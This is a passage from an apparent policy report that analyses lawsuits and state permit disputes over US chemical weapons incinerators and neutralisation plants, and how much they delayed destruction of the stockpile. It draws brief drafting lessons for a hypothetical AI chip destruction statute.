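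The two sides disagreed about alternatives to incineration mostly over how long they would take. The plaintiffs said that some newer processes could be working at Tooele in about four years, while the Army's expert estimated six and a half. The companies developing these processes had tested them only on small amounts of nerve agent in laboratories, and not on munitions of the kind stored at Tooele. Campbell considered even four years too long, given the chemical weapons stored at the depot.

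In July 1996, two months after the suit began, the Army adopted an 84-page review which found that nothing learned since 1989 required a new impact statement. Staff had finished it the day before, and the public first saw it as a court exhibit. Campbell wrote that she was "not blind to the adversarial context" but deferred to the review anyway, partly because the Supreme Court had accepted a similarly late document in its 1989 case. NEPA is a weaker check than it appears, because an agency can strengthen its record after being sued.

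Campbell refused the injunction on 13 August, and the plant began burning sarin rockets on 22 August.

### Why the risk of storage weighed against stopping

In an ordinary environmental case, an injunction prevents harm while the court decides, but at Tooele it would also have prolonged the danger of storing the weapons. About 1,000 of the roughly 30,000 stored rockets had leaked, and an earthquake or plane crash could have released enough agent to kill people outside the depot.

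The Army's 1995 risk assessment estimated that eleven days of continued storage carried the same risk of deaths as the plant's whole working life, then expected to be 6.2 years. It also estimated that storage was a hundred times riskier than disposal for the people living nearest. By the time the plaintiffs made a second request, the final study was ready and put the figure at 34 days, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Utah recorded in *Chemical Weapons Working Gp. v. US Dept. of Army* (1997). The analysts no longer assumed that one exploding storage bunker would set off all the others, or that every small spill would run out of the door.

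Storage was therefore estimated to be about 75 times as risky per day as burning, down from roughly 200 times in the earlier draft. An estimate that changes this much is not very precise, but the plaintiffs would have needed to show that it was wrong by a factor of dozens, and they did not.

The final study also found that halting the plant for a year would roughly double the total risk to people living around the depot. After the first ruling, the Army had changed the schedule to destroy the sarin first, because sarin accounted for most of the accident risk. An injunction in early 1997 would therefore have stopped the burning during the months when it reduced the risk most.

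All these figures came from the Army's side. Campbell answered the objection that they ignored long-term illness by saying that only emissions before trial counted for an injunction. Outside experts broadly agreed with the Army about storage. In *Chemical Weapons Working Group, Inc. v. United States Dept. of the Army* (1997), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit quoted a National Research Council committee's view that any safety gained from a new technology would be "more than offset by the larger cumulative risk from extended storage". This argument works only for things that are dangerous to store, so the government could not make it about a warehouse of switched-off AI chips.

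### Tooele after the burning began

The plaintiffs appealed in October 1996 and asked the appeals court for a stay, which would have stopped the plant during the appeal. The court refused on 6 December without considering the merits, because the plaintiffs should have asked Campbell first. They asked her on 11 January 1997, twelve weeks after their original request. By 4 February the plant had destroyed 11,472 sarin rockets, 38 percent of Tooele's stock of them.

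This time they had evidence from Tooele itself, chiefly the three incidents that had shut the plant during shakedown. On 23 August, the second day of burning, sarin had seeped into two enclosures around the ventilation filters. In one, the eight-hour average was 3.62 times the concentration a worker can safely breathe throughout a career. Three employees had spent about twenty minutes in the other, where the level was a quarter of that limit, and medical tests showed no exposure. Laboratory analysis revealed the leak only the next day, and the plant stayed shut until 30 August.

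In September about eight ounces of decontamination fluid dripped through a cracked floor into an electrical room. A manager for EG&G, the contractor that ran the plant, testified that staff had found and repaired hundreds of minor cracks and three major ones. In January a control-room operator violated procedure by opening a damper, which upset the air pressure. Sarin vapour drifted into an empty observation corridor, but the alarm worked and nobody inhaled any.

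Gary Millar, whom EG&G had just fired as the plant's general manager, wrote in a letter that the plant had been only marginally ready when it started. He compared its management to what preceded the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Under oath he took much of this back, saying that the plant was safe and that he had written the letter while upset and had meant it to stay private. Campbell reasonably believed the testimony over the letter, although a private letter may be franker than testimony.

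The plaintiffs also argued that nerve agent was escaping through the stack. They had some readings above zero, but all were below the level the instruments could measure reliably, and that level was more than 5,500 times lower than the permitted concentration.

Campbell refused again on 24 March 1997, after a six-day hearing. Campbell found that none of the incidents had injured anyone or harmed the environment, that their causes differed from those at Johnston Atoll, and that such faults were to be expected during shakedown. Craig Williams of the Chemical Weapons Working Group compared the situation to "standing on the dock and watching the Titanic set out to sea", according to High Country News' *shutdown attempts go up in smoke*. An official of Utah's environment department told the paper that people in Tooele County strongly supported the plant.

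The appeals court upheld the first refusal on 22 April 1997. Campbell rejected the remaining claims on 14 April 2000, in her last ruling in the dispute, according to the Department of Justice's *Federal Court Approves Weapons Destruction at Utah Facility* (2000).

That date weakens part of her earlier reasoning. In 1996 and 1997 she had treated any NEPA violation as a minor harm, because a trial was about a year away and the plant would do only a small part of its work before then. But by the time she decided the case, the plant had been burning for more than three and a half years, over half of its expected life. If the plaintiffs had been right about the impact statement, they would have won too late for the statement to influence much.

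### The claims that the courts dismissed

The courts never weighed evidence on several other claims. *Chemical Weapons Working Group v. Department of the Army* (1997), the Environmental Law Reporter's digest of the appeal decision, gives the reasons.

RCRA lets citizens sue over hazardous waste that may present an imminent danger to health or the environment. The plaintiffs brought such a claim, but Utah had already given the Army a permit to burn the agent. The appeals court held that the claim was really an attack on the permit, which RCRA does not allow in a separate federal suit. The plaintiffs had to challenge the permit through the state's own procedure, first before its board and then in its courts. Opponents of a permitted plant therefore cannot use what looks like the most natural federal claim.

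The plaintiffs also argued that the Clean Water Act's flat ban on discharging chemical warfare agents into navigable waters covered emissions from the stack. The court thought Congress could not have meant this, because it would have led to irrational results and put the act in conflict with the Clean Air Act. Since the ban has no minimum quantity, the plaintiffs' reading could have made any agent incinerator illegal, however clean.

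The plaintiffs also invoked the destruction mandate, which requires "maximum protection" for the public and the environment. The court held that the statute gave private citizens no right to sue over that requirement. They also could not enforce it through the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law for challenging federal agencies, because that act covers only final agency decisions and the court did not consider the Army's activities at Tooele to be one. Residents therefore could not enforce the mandate's strongest safety language themselves and had to depend on Congress and state regulators.

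Two smaller claims failed as well. Campbell dismissed a nuisance claim against the Army because of sovereign immunity, and against EG&G because the plaintiffs had described no injury different from the general public's. The plaintiffs also claimed that the rocket furnace could not destroy PCBs well enough at low concentrations, but the Army had a successful test burn and an engineer's calculation indicating that it could.

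### Anniston

Burning nerve agent was harder in Anniston, Alabama, than in the Utah desert. According to Grist's *Army Begins Burning Chemical Weapons in Alabama*, about 250,000 people lived within thirty miles of the plant, and the Army had never incinerated chemical weapons in such a densely populated area.

Alabama's governor sued in 2002 and dropped the case in return for protective masks and training for residents. It was the only suit described here that brought local people a practical benefit.

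In November of that year, Families Concerned About Nerve Gas Incineration sued the Army and its contractor, Westinghouse, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, in Birmingham. The defendants asked for summary judgment, meaning a decision without a trial. The court issued its opinion on those requests, *Families Concerned v. U.S. Dept. of Army* (2005), on 18 March 2005. By then the plant had been burning weapons for nineteen months, and it continued to burn them after the opinion.

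A third suit came closest to stopping the Anniston incinerator. The Army planned to start burning weapons on Wednesday 6 August 2003. Two days before, the Chemical Weapons Working Group asked a federal judge in Washington for a restraining order, arguing that the Army had neglected alternatives such as neutralisation. The Army put off the start until a hearing that Friday, as Grist reported in *Chemical Weapons Incineration in Anniston, Ala., Delayed*. Residents were still collecting gas masks. At the hearing, Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson refused the order because the plaintiffs had not shown an imminent danger, and the Army began burning the next day.

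### The Washington ruling on four incinerators

The restraining order was part of a larger case about the incinerators at Anniston, Pine Bluff, Tooele and Umatilla. That case did not end until 19 August 2009, when the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in *Chemical Weapons Working Group v. United States Department of Defense* (2009). Settlement talks took up much of the intervening time, and the court paused the case for them four times in 2005. The talks had failed by February 2006, and the two sides then submitted more evidence and arguments until March 2008. The plants kept running throughout. By the time of the ruling, the Army had destroyed more than half of the national stockpile, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Judge Tosses Chemical Weapons Incineration Suit*.

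The plaintiffs argued that by choosing neutralisation for Aberdeen, Newport, Pueblo and Blue Grass, the Army had admitted that alternatives to incineration existed. They said it should therefore write new environmental impact statements for the four sites where it was still using incineration.

Judge Richard Eaton asked first whether the Army had taken a "hard look" at the new information, and then whether its decision not to write new statements was arbitrary. He thought the Army had taken a hard look. It had reviewed the question in 1996 and in four more documents between 1999 and 2003, and the National Research Council had backed incineration for weapons that contained explosives.

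He also accepted the Army's finding that changing the method would make little difference to the environment. Neutralisation plants use a great deal of water, leave liquid waste that may count as hazardous, and also give off some dioxins. Two studies, for Pueblo in 2002 and Blue Grass in 2003, had found no significant difference in overall impact. The Army estimated that dioxin from Anniston's incinerator would raise the amount in the most exposed person's body only from 5.600 to 5.605 nanograms per kilogram over seven years.

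Eaton was also partly mistaken about the four neutralisation sites. He reasoned that they held their agent in bulk containers, which are much easier to deal with than rockets and shells. This was true of Aberdeen and Newport, but Pueblo and Blue Grass held munitions. The Army evidently thought that neutralisation could handle assembled weapons, which made the plaintiffs' argument stronger than he allowed.

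His argument about time was stronger. When the Army reviewed Anniston in 2003, nobody had run a neutralisation plant for assembled weapons at full scale. The plants at Pueblo and Blue Grass did not start until 2015 and 2019. If the Army had switched methods at the four incinerator sites, the weapons there might have stayed in storage for another decade, prolonging the accident risk that had been the deciding factor in the Tooele case.

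The Army's forecasts were not always so sound. It had left Tooele and Umatilla out of its search for alternatives because pilot tests could not begin before January 2006, by which time it expected to have destroyed most or all of the assembled weapons at both sites. But Umatilla did not burn its first weapon until 2004.

### Newport

Newport, in Indiana, had 1,269 tons of VX in steel containers and no munitions. The Army planned to neutralise the VX and then break down the leftover liquid on site with very hot, pressurised water. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Army wanted to destroy the VX sooner, so it dropped the second step and decided to send the liquid to a commercial waste plant, an option the National Research Council had suggested it consider.

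It was hard to find a plant that would take the liquid. The first choice, in Dayton, Ohio, could not get the permits, and people objected to sending the waste to a poor and largely minority neighbourhood. The second was a DuPont treatment works in New Jersey that would have discharged the treated waste into the Delaware River. The EPA raised concerns about river life and was satisfied by February 2006, but DuPont then withdrew, saying it would not be able to get the permits either. The Army had begun neutralising VX in May 2005 and was meanwhile storing the liquid in tank containers at Newport.

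In April 2007 the Army chose an incinerator that already had all its permits, run by the waste company Veolia in Port Arthur, Texas. Newport had avoided having its own incinerator by neutralising its chemical agent, but the waste from that process was burned in Port Arthur. The Sierra Club, the Chemical Weapons Working Group and residents of both towns sued to stop the shipments. In *Sierra Club v. Gates* (2007), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Indiana heard evidence from 16 to 18 July and refused an injunction on 3 August.

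The scientific dispute was about whether the liquid was still in some sense nerve agent. According to *Sierra Club v. Gates*, workers fed VX into a thousand-gallon reactor of hot sodium hydroxide and stirred it for at least two and a half hours. A batch could leave only if the laboratory found no VX using a method able to detect 20 parts per billion. Batches that failed went back into the reactor. The remaining liquid was corrosive, much like drain cleaner, and smelled bad.

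The plaintiffs cited a test that found VX at 27 parts per billion in liquid from one spill, and an older study that found VX could form again from its breakdown products. The Army's chemists replied that the spill reading must have been false, because the sample contained none of the compounds that always accompany VX in this waste. They added that the older study had used an organic solvent, whereas the Newport waste was mostly water, in which an intermediate needed to re-form VX cannot survive. Tests detected no VX in six storage containers, three of them chosen by Indiana's regulators.

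Robert Irvine, chief scientist for the contractor at Newport, had written a report earlier that year criticising a new test for VX, which he thought might miss some of the agent. He testified that he was satisfied with the method because the federal Centers for Disease Control had reviewed his data and approved it. The plaintiffs' expert still called the method invalid. The judge was not persuaded by that expert's views on whether VX could re-form, because the expert specialised in analysing chemicals, not in making or destroying them.

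Federal courts in Indiana, which is in a different circuit from Utah, apply the injunction test as a sliding scale. The better the plaintiffs' chance of winning, the less the balance of harms has to favour them. The sliding scale did little to help these plaintiffs, because the judge thought that the Army had properly considered the evidence on VX and that their challenge on this point was unlikely to succeed.

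The Army's paperwork was open to criticism because it skipped a new environmental study by classing the shipments as routine waste management. The Army's own rules do not allow this exemption for environmentally controversial actions. The Army maintained that there was no substantial dispute about the plan, even though two earlier destinations had fallen through amid local objections. Those two failures also took far more time than the lawsuit. Nearly two years passed between neutralising the first batch and choosing Port Arthur, although the Army could keep destroying VX during that time by storing the resulting liquid.

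### Time lost to the lawsuits

Litigation delayed the Tooele plant by at most about two months, since the Army got its final permits some time after 12 June 1996 and had promised to wait for the ruling of 13 August. The delay may have been shorter, because the plant took another nine days to start once it was free to, which suggests that it had not been ready all summer. Litigation delayed the Anniston plant by three days.

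The Tooele plant lost more time to its own problems than to the lawsuits. The filter leak alone shut it for six days in its first two weeks. Between 22 August 1996 and 4 February 1997, the rocket furnace ran for about 569 of nearly 4,000 hours, or one hour in seven, although no court order was in force.

| Case | Main claims | Time to decision | Days of operation lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tooele, first injunction request | Outdated impact statements; PCBs; nuisance | 62 days | At most about 60, by the Army's agreement |
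| Tooele, stay request to the appeals court | Stop the plant during the appeal | 49 days | 0 |
| Tooele, second injunction request | Leaks, cracked floors, stack emissions | 72 days | 0 |
| Tooele, appeal | First refusal; dismissal of the RCRA, Clean Water Act and "maximum protection" claims | About 6 months | 0 |
| Tooele, final ruling | Danger to health; permit violations; PCBs | 3 years 11 months from the original suit | 0 |
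| Anniston, governor's suit | Dropped in return for masks and training | No ruling | None by court order |
| Anniston, Birmingham suit | Challenge to the incinerator | About 28 months | None by court order |
| Anniston, restraining order | Failure to consider alternatives | 4 days | 3, by the Army's choice |
| Four incinerators, Washington | New impact statements on alternatives | About 6 years | 0 beyond the 3 at Anniston |
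| Newport, injunction request | NEPA, RCRA, defence and state-law claims over waste shipments | 16 days after the hearing | None by court order |

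## State-law lawsuits over Umatilla and Pueblo

In the Tooele case, a federal appeals court told opponents to challenge a state permit through the state's own procedure. Opponents of the Umatilla incinerator did so from 1997 to 2009, suing Oregon's regulators instead of the Army. They argued that the state had broken its own law by approving incineration when better methods existed. In Colorado, the state itself sued. It wanted the Army to destroy the weapons at Pueblo faster and tried to use a hazardous-waste rule to hold it to a deadline.

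### Oregon's best-available-technology duty

Umatilla held 3,717 tons of agent, about 12 percent of the national stockpile, and more than 60 percent of that was mustard in steel bulk containers. Under Oregon's hazardous-waste statute (Oregon Legislature, *Hazardous Waste and Hazardous Materials II*, 2023), the state's Environmental Quality Commission cannot permit a new treatment plant until it finds, among other things, that the plant "uses the best available technology for treating or disposing of hazardous waste" and will have no major adverse effect on public health and safety or on the environment of adjacent lands. The statute defines "person" to include the United States, so the Army had to meet these tests too.

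Oregon law requires a comparison with other methods, so an incinerator could pass every trial burn and still fail this requirement if something better was available. The Government Accountability Project, a Washington group that represented the opponents, called the requirement unique to Oregon. It was weak in practice because the commission had to make its finding before construction, while the plant's design, the alternatives and knowledge of the waste kept changing for years.

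The commission had a substantial record when it issued the permit in February 1997. Over seven months, its staff had held four public hearings and the commissioners had held seven work sessions. The state's consultant had found no major adverse effects, and the Army's consultant had concluded that incineration was less risky than continued storage.

### Challenges to the 1997 permit

G.A.S.P., a non-profit based in Hermiston, near the depot, sued that year in the state circuit court in Portland, along with the Sierra Club, the Oregon Wildlife Federation and individual plaintiffs. The court sent part of the permit decision back for clarification. In March 1999 the commission answered that it considered incineration the safest way to destroy the weapons. Judge Michael Marcus upheld that answer in June 2000, accepting that incineration was the best available technology even without the carbon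 filters the Army was then installing, according to the East Oregonian's *Judge rules against GASP* (2000).

The original case went to appeal, and the opponents won a second hearing. In *G.A.S.P. v. Environmental Quality Commission* (2005), the Oregon Court of Appeals rejected their claim to a trial-like hearing before the commission, because the permit law protects the public as a whole and gives nearby residents no special legal right. But it also held that when an agency decides without such a hearing, the reviewing court must let both sides add evidence. The circuit court had not allowed this, and the opponents had never been able to cross-examine the consultants the commission relied on or introduce evidence of anything that had happened since February 1997.

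The plant was already running by the time of this ruling in March 2005. The commission had approved the start of burning in August 2004, and in September the appeals court refused to suspend the permit while it considered the case. The judges also warned that "piecemeal litigation" was in nobody's interest. The opponents already had another suit under way in the circuit court.

### Protection for whistleblowers

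That suit began in September 2000, after the commission refused to revoke the permit. The Army joined it to defend the plant. According to the Oregon Court of Appeals' *G.A.S.P. v. Environmental Quality Commission* (2008), the opponents called an Army employee named Cramer to give expert evidence about the systems that detect escaping agent. The Army invoked regulations that bar its employees from giving expert testimony for anyone but the United States, and its lawyer said that if Cramer testified, "he does so at his own peril". Judge Marcus ruled that a federal whistleblower law overrode those regulations, but Cramer still declined to give his opinion because he feared reprisals.

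This affected Marcus's July 2004 decision, though he did not punish the Army for it. He found that safety at the plant depended on monitors the state knew were fallible, and that a substantial minority of workers were afraid to raise concerns even with their own supervisors. In those circumstances, he wrote, "no reasonable agency would fail to require whistleblower protections". He rejected all the opponents' other arguments.

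The state had argued firmly against the change, but it amended the permit before Marcus entered his final judgment. The amendment required the Army and its contractor to tell workers to report safety concerns, to take unresolved ones to the state, and to expect no retaliation. When the opponents asked for their legal costs, the state's lawyers described the amendment as voluntary. The appeals court called that "specious" and upheld an award of $87,000 in attorney fees, out of nearly $294,000 requested.

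Marcus thought workers and people living downwind were probably "considerably safer" because of the opponents' efforts. Nobody measured the effect, but he had heard the evidence and ruled against the opponents on nearly everything else. The change also delayed the programme little or not at all, since the commission approved the start of burning the month after his decision.

### The April 2007 order

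When the 1997 case returned to Marcus, the opponents had new test results showing that American mustard agent contained more mercury than anyone had assumed. The likely cause at Umatilla was that workers in the 1940s had filled improperly cleaned containers. Over the decades solids settled at the bottom, and some samples of this residue had high mercury levels. A furnace can break down mustard agent but not mercury, which is an element. The mercury ends up in the exhaust gas, where the plant has to capture it.

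On 17 April 2007, Marcus ordered the state to reassess the incinerator (Dworkin, 2007, *Judge orders review of weapons incineration*, The Oregonian). Courthouse News quotes his finding that the mercury could be "enormously higher than assumed when the permit was issued" and that neither burning nor the planned carbon filters would eliminate it. His final judgment returned three questions to the commission: how to treat the mustard with high mercury levels, how to treat secondary waste, and whether the carbon filters were part of the best available technology. Secondary waste is waste from the work itself, such as used protective suits and contaminated filters.

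Sending a decision back in this way is called a remand. Oregon's courts ask only whether a reasonable person could make the agency's finding from the evidence. If not, the agency has to decide again, and it can reach the same result with better evidence or reasons. The judge does not choose a technology and need not cancel the permit.

Marcus did not stop the plant from burning nerve agent, and it finished its sarin in July 2007. By August 2007, however, it was storing secondary waste instead of destroying it, according to the agenda in the Oregon Department of Environmental Quality's *Oregon Environmental Quality Commission Meeting Materials 08/16/2007* (2007). By 13 August 2008 the plant had destroyed 206,284 munitions and containers, which were 94 percent of the items but 35 percent of the agent by weight, according to the department's *Oregon Environmental Quality Commission Meeting Materials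 08/22/2008* (2008). One of the opponents' lawyers believed that the ruling barred the plant from starting on the mustard, but the operators expected to be busy with VX until the end of 2008 and planned to start on mustard in October 2009.

### What the state changed

The original design had a separate incinerator for secondary waste and dunnage, the pallets and packing that come with munitions. Other plants had tried such incinerators with poor results. The state's staff proposed instead using two of the plant's other furnaces, including the metal parts furnace, which stood idle for two to eight hours a day. After litigation the commission reopened public comment, the Tri-City Herald reported, and in June 2008 it approved the proposal. The operators had asked to drop the dunnage incinerator as early as October 2005, so the court order probably did not cause the switch, but it made the commission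 justify the new arrangement in public.

The question about the filters was mostly about wording. In 2004 the commission accepted the filters as an integral part of the plant but did not use the statutory phrases "best available technology" and "no adverse impact". In August 2008 its staff asked it to add those phrases.

Only the mustard presented a real choice of technology, and the commission's lawyer warned that making that choice well might take longer. The state considered incineration, neutralisation and a new process that detonates munitions inside a vacuum chamber. The opponents had a better argument here than in the federal lawsuits. The Washington judge who ruled on four incinerators in 2009 relied partly on the fact that nobody had neutralised assembled weapons at full scale. But Umatilla's mustard was in bulk containers, and the Army had already neutralised 1,800 tons of mustard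 at Aberdeen.

Neutralisation also had problems. According to Courthouse News, one objection was that its residue "would likely require additional treatment by incineration", as the liquid from Newport did. Neutralisation would not destroy the mercury either, but would leave it in a sludge for landfill. Umatilla already had a working incinerator, whereas a neutralisation plant would have needed a new design and new permits while the mustard stayed in storage. The commission again found that its plan used the best available technology.

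The opponents sued again on 31 October 2008. They challenged the state's approval of a trial burn for the mercury-bearing mustard, arguing that safer methods than incineration were available. They also claimed that the state had let the Army violate hazardous-waste law and operate without a Clean Air Act permit or an adequate analysis of the waste. After three days of hearings in October 2009, Marcus ruled for the state on every point, according to the Army news release *Oregon Judge Rules for Army in Incineration Lawsuit* (Mahall, 2009). He had ruled against the state in 2004 and 2007, so he did not always side with it. By the time of the 2009 ruling, the plant was already burning mustard, and the Army said it had taken extra steps to keep the mercury inside the system.

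Mahall describes this as the sixth suit over Umatilla and says that in every one the court dismissed the case or ruled for the Army. That is roughly true of the final outcomes, since the opponents never stopped the incinerator, but it leaves out the 2004 ruling, which changed the permit, and the 2007 ruling, which made the state decide again about the mustard.

### Colorado's attempt to set a date for Pueblo

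In 2005 the Army had no working plant at Pueblo. The depot stored more than 2,600 tons of mustard in shells and mortar rounds, in 98 earth-covered concrete bunkers called igloos. Contractors broke ground on a neutralisation plant in September 2004, but the Defense Department suspended the design work a month later and construction early in 2005. Construction resumed that March on a smaller version of the plant.

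Four of the igloos held leaking munitions and contaminated protective equipment. Everyone agreed that these were hazardous waste, and Colorado had permitted their storage since 1992. The other 94 held munitions that still worked. On 14 June 2005 the state told the depot for the first time that it considered these hazardous waste too, and gave the depot thirty days to apply for a storage permit. The depot's commander replied that a usable weapon is not waste. The depot applied anyway, about two weeks late, calling the application a matter of "comity", or courtesy between governments.

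In February 2006 the state issued a compliance order, finding that the depot had stored waste without a permit and had delayed building the plant. The state let storage continue for the time being but required a treatment plan, with the plant to be built by September 2007 and the weapons destroyed by 29 April 2012 or the date in the depot's plan. The depot first planned to finish in 2020, then a year later changed this to 2021.

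In June 2008, Colorado issued a second order requiring a new plan for finishing the destruction by 31 December 2017, with interim deadlines the state could enforce. When the depot appealed through the state's administrative process, Colorado withdrew the order and sued in federal court.

### The arguments over preemption

Colorado sued under a state rule that bans storing hazardous waste that may not go to landfill, except while the owner collects enough to treat. Federal rules contain a similar ban. These bans keep owners from storing waste indefinitely to avoid paying for treatment. Colorado knew the Army could not empty the igloos at once. It wanted the court to declare the storage illegal and order the Army to follow a schedule the state had approved.

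Colorado had a respectable case. RCRA let it set stricter rules than the EPA's and required federal agencies to obey them. The state also argued that it could not be in conflict with Congress, because it was asking for the final date that Congress had by then written into the destruction mandate, the end of 2017. It even claimed that it could require an earlier date, since the mandate said "not later than".

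The federal government relied only on conflict preemption, and it had the burden of proving the conflict. It argued that the Army could not obey a ban on storing the weapons and also keep them until it had a plant to destroy them.

A trial judge agreed, and in September 2012 the Tenth Circuit upheld the decision, calling the case "difficult". The judges concluded that the destruction mandate implicitly required the Army to store the weapons at Pueblo until it destroyed them. Congress had forbidden the Army to move them out of Colorado and required it to destroy them in a specially built plant by 2017.

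Colorado lost its case even though it sought the same final deadline that Congress had set, 2017. Congress had repeatedly changed the destruction method and the deadline, and the Tenth Circuit inferred that Congress wanted to keep control of the timing. A state with its own enforceable milestones would have been "a second enforcer", and the judges expected Colorado to keep enforcing the 2017 deadline even if Congress changed it. Congress later moved the deadline to the end of 2023. If Colorado had won a court order enforcing the 2017 deadline, the Army would have been violating state law by doing something that Congress allowed.

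The Army's own plan ran about four years past Congress's deadline, but the state that tried to enforce that deadline lost. The ruling left enforcement to Congress, which had so far mostly responded to missed deadlines by extending them.

### How far the Pueblo decision reaches

The decision does not free the Army from state hazardous-waste law as a whole, because its formal conclusion concerns only the ban on storage. In one sentence, the judges write more broadly that federal law preempts "Colorado's authority to regulate the Depot's chemical weapons", but they add the qualification "under the circumstances presented here".

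The judges assumed, without deciding, that a usable weapon is hazardous waste, because the ban would fail either way. They also left intact the waiver of sovereign immunity, which covers state permits and conditions on treatment and storage. The government had not argued that Congress had preempted all state law in the field, so ordinary state rules on matters such as emissions, spills and record-keeping could still apply wherever the Army could follow them without disrupting Congress's schedule. The current text of the mandate also suggests that state rules can apply, since it makes destruction wait for measures that state permits require.

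Colorado had also applied the storage ban to the four igloos of leaking munitions, which were hazardous waste under any definition, and it lost on those too. So the conflict with Congress's schedule decided the case, regardless of the weapons' legal status.

Colorado's best precedent was its own 1993 case, in which the same court let it enforce hazardous-waste rules at a federal site during a cleanup under the Superfund law, the federal statute on contaminated land. But the Superfund law has two savings clauses, provisions that expressly preserve state law, while the destruction mandate has none. RCRA has one, but it provides only that RCRA itself does not prevent stricter state rules.

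### The drafting lesson

A detailed federal schedule can override a conflicting state rule even without an express waiver from Congress. If a chip destruction statute specified where owners must hold their chips, how to destroy them and by what date, it would probably override a state rule that made holding them illegal, for the same reason. This conclusion applies existing case law to a hypothetical statute, and courts outside the western states covered by the Tenth Circuit would not have to follow that case law.

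A deadline alone would give weaker protection against state-law lawsuits. The Tenth Circuit relied on 27 years of amendments to show that Congress was managing the programme closely, and a new statute would have no such history. Its first version would therefore have to specify interim dates, permitted methods, storage sites, and who may change them. If the drafters wanted states to keep some powers, they could list those powers in a savings clause. They should also name someone who can enforce the dates, because a schedule strong enough to override a state that wants to block destruction would also override one that wants to speed it up.

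Implied preemption is also slow to establish. Colorado sued in 2008, and the appeals court ruled four years later. The delay did little harm at Pueblo because the Army kept storing the weapons and building its plant in the meantime. MIRI's draft treaty allows 120 days to move large clusters of chips into monitored facilities. If a court suspended that work while it considered a similar case, the delay could be many times longer than the deadline allows.

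## How much of the delay came from permits and lawsuits

The first deadline for destroying the stockpile was 30 September 1994, and the Blue Grass plant destroyed the last rocket almost 29 years later. No court ordered a plant to stop, and the longest pause the Army agreed to while waiting for a ruling was about two months. Permit problems probably added between one and three years at a typical site. More of the delay came from plants that ran far more slowly than the Army had forecast, and from the years it spent looking for an alternative to incineration at Pueblo and Blue Grass. Permits were part of the reason for that search, since Colorado and Kentucky could have refused to permit an incinerator.

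These are rough estimates. GAO's reports on the programme list many causes of delay, but none of the reports discussed here divides the whole delay among them. The causes also overlapped. If a plant lacks both a permit and construction money, getting the permit early saves no time, so adding up the separate delays would exaggerate the total.

The Army, for example, originally expected to finish the tests on Johnston Atoll in December 1990, but the Secretary of Defense did not certify them until August 1993, 32 months late. By law, no mainland plant could start testing before then. But builders did not finish the Tooele plant until July 1993, so the law delayed it by about a month, and no other mainland plant was ready to test. The problems on Johnston Atoll delayed Tooele mostly by forcing design changes.

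### Rising costs and changing explanations

The Army's cost estimate rose from $1.7 billion in 1985 to about $32 billion for the whole programme in 2005. Estimates from 1999 onward also cover chemical materials outside the stockpile, which made up about $1.4 billion of the 1999 estimate.

| Year of estimate | Estimated cost | Expected end of destruction |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | $1.7 billion | September 1994 |
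| 1988 | $3.1 billion | April 1997 |
| 1991 | $6.5 billion | July 1999 |
| 1996 | $12.4 billion | December 2004 |
| 1999 | $14.9 billion | April 2007 |
| 2001 | $24 billion | May 2011, with no date for Pueblo or Blue Grass |
| 2005 | $32 billion | June 2017, not counting Pueblo or Blue Grass |

GAO's explanations changed as the programme progressed. In 1991, when the Army had just postponed the finish by 27 months, GAO attributed much of the slip to systemisation, which is the testing of equipment before live agent is used. It also listed permits, equipment purchases and the late tests on Johnston Atoll. The cost estimate had doubled since 1988, with running the plants accounting for about 18 percent of the increase and emergency preparation for about 7 percent.

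By 1997 the Army was trying to get permits for most of its mainland plants, and disagreement over incineration was the main reason for delay. Hinton (1997), testifying for GAO before a House subcommittee in *Chemical Weapons and Materiel*, said that cost and schedule depended largely on whether states and communities accepted the disposal method. Some states had changed their requirements for health risk assessments well after the work had begun. In about a year, construction schedules had slipped by four months at Umatilla, six at Anniston, nine at Pine Bluff and ten at Pueblo. The estimated cost of emergency preparation had grown to $1.03 billion, nine times the 1988 figure, mostly because the destruction was running late and the Army had managed the money badly.

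In 2000 GAO reported that permits and other approvals had taken two to three years longer than the Army anticipated. Opponents were pursuing legal challenges in Utah, Alabama, Oregon and Arkansas, but GAO noted that "litigation has not forced delays to the program". It attributed the growing cost of destroying the stockpile to optimistic estimates, safety improvements, technical problems and new legal requirements, but did not say how much each contributed.

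Three years later GAO also blamed management. Oversight had moved between the Defense Department and the Army three times, five people had held one senior Army post since December 2001, and a new programme manager had resigned after four months. A Defense Department official described the usual approach to problems as crisis management. GAO did not estimate how many months of delay these problems caused.

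The 1997 testimony suggests that permits and local politics held up the programme. GAO's *Chemical Demilitarization* (2007), written when most of the plants were running, attributes the latest extensions mainly to slow destruction of the weapons. Each is probably right about its own period.

### Plants that ran slowly

In May 2000 GAO thought the Army could destroy about 90 percent of the stockpile by April 2007. States had already issued the permits to build plants at the seven sites that held this 90 percent, and no court stopped any of the plants afterwards. But the Army had destroyed only just over 27 percent of the stockpile by March 2004, according to GAO, and 45 percent by June 2007. Neither the original permits nor court orders can explain the shortfall at those seven sites.

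The Army's schedule revisions also suggest that slow operation contributed more to the delay than late starts did. The table shows GAO's count of how many months the planned dates moved. The last column uses the Defense Department's 2005 independent estimate.

| Site | Start, 1998 to 2001 schedule | Finish, 1998 to 2001 schedule | Finish, 2003 to 2005 schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tooele | Already running | 53 | 91 |
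| Anniston | 7 | 67 | 61 |
| Umatilla | 18 | 68 | 74 |
| Pine Bluff | 17 | 50 | 72 |
| Aberdeen | 15 | 40 | No figure |
| Newport | 36 | 60 | 73 |

In the 2001 revision, the Army pushed back the opening dates of the five plants that had not yet opened by an average of 19 months and their finish dates by an average of 57 months. It therefore expected about two-thirds of the delay to come after the plants opened.

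Its earlier forecasts had been very optimistic. GAO found that schedules from 2001 to 2003 assumed every plant could match the five best weeks at Johnston Atoll and Tooele. In practice a plant could keep up that pace only briefly, because agent drained slowly from the munitions, equipment jammed, and permits limited how fast the plant could run. The 2005 schedule overcorrected. Umatilla finished its 91,442 sarin rockets a year ahead of that schedule, and by 2007 the sites were between 2 and 39 months ahead. The last column of the table therefore shows forecast delays, not all of which occurred.

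Accidents and surprises caused further delay. Tooele stopped destroying agent for about nine months from July 2002 after a worker came into contact with nerve agent during routine maintenance. Investigators found that some safety procedures were inadequate and that workers had not followed others. Tooele's mustard agent later turned out to contain more mercury than planners had assumed, and modifying the plant to handle it added another twelve months to the schedule.

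### What "environmental permitting" included

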